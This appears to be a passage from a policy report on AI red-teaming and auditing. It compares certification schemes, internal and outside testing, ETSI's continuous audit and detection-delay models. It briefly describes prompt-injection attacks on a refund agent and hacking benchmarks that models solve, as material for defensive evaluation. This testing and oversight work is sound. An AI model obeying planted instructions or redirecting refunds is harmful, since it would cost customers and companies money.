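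When testers give two models the same tasks under the same conditions, buyers can compare the models directly. Irregular ran Sol and Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of hacking tasks against current software and hardware. Gooding reports that Astra solved 86 of the 226 tasks and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that neither model solved any task in the hardest group. Companies' internal figures rarely allow this comparison, because each company chooses its own attacks and definition of success.

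Fixed tests become less reliable as models learn about them. OpenAI warned that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test based on known software flaws, may be inflated because the model had seen some of those flaws in training. So it built another test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Certifiers could similarly replace part of a test before each round and keep the rest unchanged so that results remain comparable from year to year.

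## How the arrangements compare, and whether internal red-teaming can replace an outside test

Of the main certificates, laws and evaluation programmes of late 2026, only AIUC-1 requires outsiders to attack every system it covers.

| Arrangement | Who attacks | What the assessors may see | Evidence required | How often | Who decides | Who may read the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | The agent, its code, settings and logs | Attack results, working controls and fixes | Attacks every quarter, full audit every year | AIUC | The vendor, and buyers if it shares the report |
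| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company or its contractor | Documents, staff and records | Test plans, results and fixes | Audit every year, renewal every three | The certifier | The company, which can show others its certificate |
| HITRUST | The company or its contractor | Policies and a sample of security reports | Tests before new models go live and at least yearly | Certificate lasts one or two years | HITRUST | The company, which can share it |
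| EU AI Act, biometric systems that need a notified body | The provider, and the body if the provider's tests fall short | Documents and data, and the model as a last resort | Technical documentation and test results | Before sale, then periodic audits | The notified body | The provider and regulators |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The developer, and sometimes outsiders under the Code of Practice | What the developer agrees to share | Documented adversarial tests | No fixed interval | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | The developer and regulators |
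| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to | What the company agrees to share | Whatever supports the auditor's findings | No fixed interval | The auditor reports but doesn't pass or fail | The company |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, if its safety plan promises attacks | Materials the audit reasonably needs | Proof that the developer followed its plan | Every year from 2028 | The auditor reports, and the attorney general can sue | The developer in full, the public with redactions |
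| METR at Anthropic | METR, if it chooses | Nearly everything Anthropic's risk staff see | METR chooses | Ongoing | METR gives an opinion | The public, with narrow redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo and OpenAI | Selected models, records and staff | Evidence on four claims | One four-month assessment | Apollo gives an opinion | The public, with redactions |
| Continuous internal red-teaming | The company's staff and programs | Almost everything | The company chooses | All year | The company | The company, which publishes what it likes |

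In every outside arrangement, the company influences the result before testing starts by setting the scope, picking the assessor or both. No arrangement has a public limit on how many attacks may succeed. The arrangements differ most in what the assessor can do about a bad result. A certifier or notified body can refuse a certificate, while the auditors in California and Illinois and the embedded evaluators can only report what they found. The assessors with the best access lack this power. METR sees more of Anthropic than any certifier sees of a vendor but can't block a release, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier can refuse a vendor a certificate without watching anyone attack its agent.

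### The case for replacing outside tests

Much of the case for continuous red-teaming comes from companies that sell automated testing. Palo Alto Networks' *The 3Cs of AI Red Teaming* (2025) promotes one such product and argues that manual red-teaming "cannot scale at the speed of AI". Each round of fine-tuning changes how well an application resists attack, and a small edit to its instructions or guardrails can greatly change its answers. In an agent, these effects multiply across the connected parts. The company therefore built its tool to run within developers' software release process, so that every change gets a security test alongside the usual functional tests.

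Palo Alto Networks also argues that attacks must fit the application. It gives the example of an agent that reads support emails and opens refund tickets, and so has access to customers' personal data. Asking this agent how to build a bomb would reveal little about its real risks. The company's tool works out what an application does, then devises attacks for it, drawing on more than 500 attack vectors. That figure is the vendor's own and, like the test counts that companies advertise for AIUC-1, doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded.

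Internal testers also have deeper access and can report a fault directly to the engineers who will fix it. Their work should cost less too. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a basic outside audit of a leading AI developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a more thorough one about $1 million or more. Four basic audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million. An outside test of a refund agent should cost far less, but the vendor would still pay skilled people for each round. Rerunning an automated attack mainly costs computing time.

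Palo Alto Networks doesn't claim that its product can replace an outside audit or certificate. But for most high-risk uses, EU law already accepts the provider's own assessment in place of an outside one.

These are good reasons to test often, but how often a system is tested doesn't determine whether the testing is independent. An outside firm could connect its own attack program to the vendor's release process and attack each new version within an hour. A vendor that buys a red-teaming tool gets attacks that outsiders designed, but it still decides what to attack, when to stop and which results to share. It is harder for outsiders to match an internal team's deep access, though METR's terms at Anthropic come close.

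### The case against

Brundage and colleagues object to companies "checking their own homework", which they say has a mixed record in other industries. They argue that even an internal audit department with some independence from the product teams is too close to the company to give credible assurance on its own. Several of the co-authors work for assessors, including AIUC, and so have an interest in this conclusion.

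Independence matters even if everyone at the company is honest. An internal team has to decide which attacks are realistic, when it has tried hard enough, and whether a fault in last month's version still belongs in the report. If the team decides each uncertain case in the company's favor, the final figure can make the agent look much safer than it is, even if every statement in the report is true.

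Internal testers may also share the blind spots of the people who built the system, in which case running the same tests more often won't help. The pilot at OpenAI supports this objection, because two outsiders found gaps in the company's monitoring that its staff had missed. But outsiders have blind spots too, and one outside firm, Irregular, left its tests connected to the internet for months without noticing.

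Many outside test reports go only to the company that paid for them, which weakens a third objection to internal tests, that outsiders can't see the results. Google DeepMind published its own unflattering results for Gemini, while a buyer may never see the report behind a vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Whether an outside test gives the public more information depends on a duty to publish, as in Illinois, or on terms like METR's.

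Outside tests can also be too shallow to replace good internal ones. Brundage and colleagues write that a basic audit lasting a few weeks can detect dangerous abilities that show up under standard methods, glaring gaps between policies and documents, and basic safeguard failures. It would miss abilities that only a skilled tester could bring out, and anything the company deliberately hid. A company that cut its internal red team to pay for such an audit would probably end up less safe.

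### The case for using both

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. The Forum represents the developers, who have an interest in keeping control of their own testing. It doesn't claim that internal work can replace outside assessments, and it accepts that outsiders may notice problems the developer has overlooked. However, it would let internal staff carry out some open-ended assessments if they were sufficiently independent of the teams that normally test the model.

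Brundage and colleagues also want both kinds of testing, but this is their main disagreement with the Forum. A separate internal team could bring new ideas and catch a colleague's mistake, which may be enough for a company deciding what to fix. It isn't enough for a customer who suspects the company as a whole would rather not find a fault, because everyone on the team still works for that company.

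Brundage and colleagues propose matching each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and automated monitoring would cover settings and behaviour that can change daily. For the refund agent, this might mean a yearly audit of how staff approve refunds, an outside attack whenever the vendor changes the model, and automated attacks every night. An outside lead auditor would consider all the evidence together, so that clean nightly results didn't obscure a problem found in the yearly audit.

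### How long a new fault goes unnoticed

A simple model can help compare rare, skilled tests with frequent, weaker ones. Suppose a test takes place every T days and catches a particular fault with probability d, independently each time. If the fault appears at a random time, the next test comes T/2 days later on average. On average, (1 − d)/d tests miss the fault before one catches it, and each miss adds T days. The mean delay before detection is therefore T/2 + T(1 − d)/d.

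| Test | Days between tests (T) | Chance of catching the fault each time (d) | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test every quarter | 91 | 0.5 | About 137 days |
| Perfect outside test every quarter | 91 | 1 | About 46 days |
| Internal test every day | 1 | 0.05 | About 20 days |
| Internal test that can't see the fault | 1 | 0 | Never finds it |

The daily test finds the fault much sooner on average, even though it is ten times less likely to catch it on any one occasion. The outside test would be faster on average only if the daily test's chance of catching the fault fell below about 0.7% a day. Even an outside test that was certain to catch the fault would take more than twice as long as the daily test, because it couldn't find the fault until the next visit.

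The last row shows why to keep the outside test. If the internal suite never plants instructions in order notes, it cannot find an agent's weakness to them, however often it runs. Only the outside test can find that fault, and it would take 137 days on average. If the internal suite can't detect one fault in five, internal testing alone would never find those faults. Both tests together would eventually find every fault, with an average delay of a little over 40 days.

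The model overstates how quickly daily testing finds faults because it treats each run as an independent chance to catch them. A suite that sends the same attacks every night will mostly get the same answers. Some faults are also harder to catch than others, which raises the mean delay. If half of all faults have a 9% chance of discovery each day and half have a 1% chance, the average chance is still 5%, but the mean delay is 55 days instead of 20.

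It also leaves out how quickly products change. If the vendor replaces the model every 30 days and each new model replaces the old faults with new ones, a quarterly outside test has only about a 16% chance of catching a particular fault before it disappears. Thirty daily tests would have a 79% chance. In this case, having outsiders test each new model would help more than slightly improving the quarterly test.

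All these values are illustrative. To measure each team's d, a company could plant harmless faults in a test copy of its agent and record how often the team finds them. When an outsider found a genuine fault, the company could run the same attack on archived versions to learn when the fault first appeared. It could then run its own test suite on those versions to see whether the suite would have caught the fault. Ideally, companies would publish when each serious fault appeared, when they repaired it, and who found it. OpenAI's timeline of the attack on Hugging Face contains some of these dates, but one incident is not enough to estimate these values.

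### ETSI's continuous audit

ETSI, the European standards body, has designed a hybrid in which a company's own systems continuously produce evidence that an outside body can use to grant or withdraw a certificate. The EU AI Act doesn't require this method, published as *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), but ETSI expects future harmonised standards to call for continuous assessment. Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that helped develop the specification, says in *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* that it is the first for tracking legal requirements on AI continuously and automatically.

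The company first collects the requirements that apply to its system, from laws, standards, its own policies or customers' demands. It then turns each one into something a program can measure, with a threshold and a testing frequency. ETSI gives the example of an assistant that summarises support tickets and might leak customers' personal data. The same steps could cover the refund agent:

| Step | ETSI's ticket assistant | A version for the refund agent |
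|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No readable personal data in answers or logs | No refund to a card other than the one that paid |
| Frequency | Weekly, and whenever a new version goes live | Daily, and whenever a new version goes live |
| Metric and threshold | At most 0.5% of outputs and log entries contain personal data | At most 0.1% of attacks redirect a refund |
| Measurement | A program scans logs and sampled outputs for names, emails and phone numbers | A program attacks a copy of the agent and checks its tool calls |
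| Result | 0.3%, so the system conforms | No successes in 5,000 attempts, so the system conforms |

The program compares each result with its threshold and updates the system's status. New rounds of measurements follow a schedule, but unusual events such as a drop in performance or a security alert can also trigger one. If a result misses its threshold, the system loses its conforming status or has it adjusted, and the next round tests whether the repair worked. In ETSI's second example, a sales forecasting system fails because its live data no longer resembles its training data. The automatic report marks the system as temporarily non-conforming, and the company has eight days to retrain it.

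Who checks the results depends on the path the company chooses. Under self-assessment, the company reviews its own report and records its own status. Under third-party assessment, an outside body reviews the report and its supporting evidence and reaches its own conclusion. For certification, an accredited certifier audits the evidence. The certifier could also use software to check evidence as it arrives and automatically renew or revoke the certificate. ETSI calls a certificate maintained this way a "living certificate". The company is liable for supplying the evidence and for its integrity, and the certifier is liable for applying the rules correctly and impartially.

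A living certificate would fix the worst problem with a four-year certificate, since a failure could end the living certificate within days. But random variation would make automatic decisions erratic. If the ticket assistant's true leak rate is 0.4% of outputs and the program samples 1,000 outputs a week, the measured rate will exceed the 0.5% threshold about one week in five by chance. An assistant with a true rate of 0.7% will pass about three weeks in ten. ETSI requires companies to identify the sources of uncertainty in their measurements, but a certifier would still need a rule for taking that uncertainty into account. Revoking the certificate only after three failures in a row would reduce false alarms for the assistant with the 0.4% rate to about 1% of three-week periods, but it would also leave an unsafe system certified for at least two more weeks.

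A more serious weakness is that the company takes the lead in choosing metrics and thresholds. An outside assessor has to verify or accept these choices where that applies, and ETSI requires the company to justify each threshold by how people will use the system. At the example's 0.5% threshold, an assistant that handled 10,000 tickets a week could leak personal data in 50 answers a week and still conform. The fictional company set its threshold above zero because detection tools raise false alarms, but that threshold would also allow real leaks.

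ETSI's method requires measuring robustness and cybersecurity, but it doesn't specifically require red-teaming. Both of its examples measure systems in ordinary use, when nobody may be attacking them. A refund agent could therefore get excellent results for months and still be fooled by the first customer who tried a clever trick. Like any internal suite, the automated test can't find a fault that none of its metrics cover. The method doesn't prevent a certifier from adding outside attacks, and adding them would make it a much better substitute for AIUC-1's quarterly tests.

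The outside body also depends on the evidence the company sends. ETSI requires encryption, restricted access and checks that nobody has altered the records, which should stop most later tampering. These measures can't reveal a refund that the agent never logged. To find one, someone would have to compare the logs with the payment company's records.

### When an auditor could rely on internal results

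Financial auditors already have rules for using work done by a company's own staff. Under the main international rule, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, the outside auditor must decide whether internal audit work is usable, in which areas and how far, according to IIA Netherlands' *New International Auditing Standard to Increase External Auditors' Scrutiny of Internal Audit*. To decide this, the auditor evaluates the internal team's independence, policies and competence, and whether its work is systematic and disciplined. The American rule also requires an assessment of competence and objectivity, according to the IIA, the professional body for internal auditors.

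An AI auditor could start the same way, by asking who can overrule the red team and who sets its budget. Judging the team's competence would be harder, because AI red-teamers have nothing comparable to internal auditors' detailed professional standards. Those standards have changed completely since 2003, and the IIA has asked the American regulator to update its rule from that year. Red-teamers may also be less separate from the work they check than internal auditors are, since a red team whose attacks help train the model is partly testing its own product.

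If the team seems sound, the auditor should repeat a sample of its tests. The Frontier Model Forum says that outsiders usually repeat tests whose results are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. It reports that this can expose programming errors, biased scoring, and results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. The auditor should also pick some tests at random, because a company that can guess the sample can prepare for it.

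The sample has to be large enough to detect a wrong figure. Suppose the vendor of the refund agent reports an attack success rate of 1%, and the auditor repeats 300 randomly chosen attempts. If the figure is right, there is about a 3% chance of seeing seven or more successes. If the true rate is 3%, that chance is about 79%. Seven or more successes would be a good reason to question the vendor's figure, but fewer than seven wouldn't prove it right.

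An auditor who only repeats the company's tests won't find what those tests miss, so the auditor also needs attacks the company has never seen. If the company's own attacks succeed 1% of the time and the auditor's succeed 20% of the time, the company has probably tuned its defences to its own tests. Google DeepMind found a similar gap between replayed and adaptive attacks on Gemini. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's attacks without the auditor's consent, so that the attacks remain useful for the next audit. An auditor can also hide distinctive text in the test. If a later model shows signs of having been trained on that text, the company has probably broken its promise.

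The auditor also needs the raw logs and should choose which ones to read. METR and Redwood Research substantially revised their report on the Hugging Face attack after seeing transcripts beyond OpenAI's first selection. If a company withholds records without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count this against the company, as financial auditors can. Otherwise, a company would benefit from hiding bad results.

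Logs don't record everything, so staff need a protected way to tell the auditor about problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest confidential channels and rewards for people who report wrongdoing. An engineer could then disclose that a manager had ended a test early, even if the log showed only a completed run. Apollo's terms at OpenAI would make this difficult. A credible report should also entitle the auditor to demand more records.

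Financial auditing has one more arrangement that could suit AI well. IAASB's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* covers internal auditors who work directly for the outside auditor, who directs, supervises and reviews their work, where the law allows it. Someone auditing an AI system could similarly write 200 new attacks, give them to the vendor's red team and watch the team run them. The work would go much faster because the vendor's staff know how to operate the agent and where its logs are, and the model would never have to leave the vendor's premises. The auditor would still choose the attacks and grade the results.

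How much an auditor relies on internal results should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. For rude replies, an auditor might accept the vendor's figures after a small check. For payments, the auditor should run a full set of attacks and repeat them after any change to the model or the refund tool. If the unseen attacks succeed much more often than the vendor's own, the auditor should stop using the vendor's figures for that risk and test the agent from scratch.
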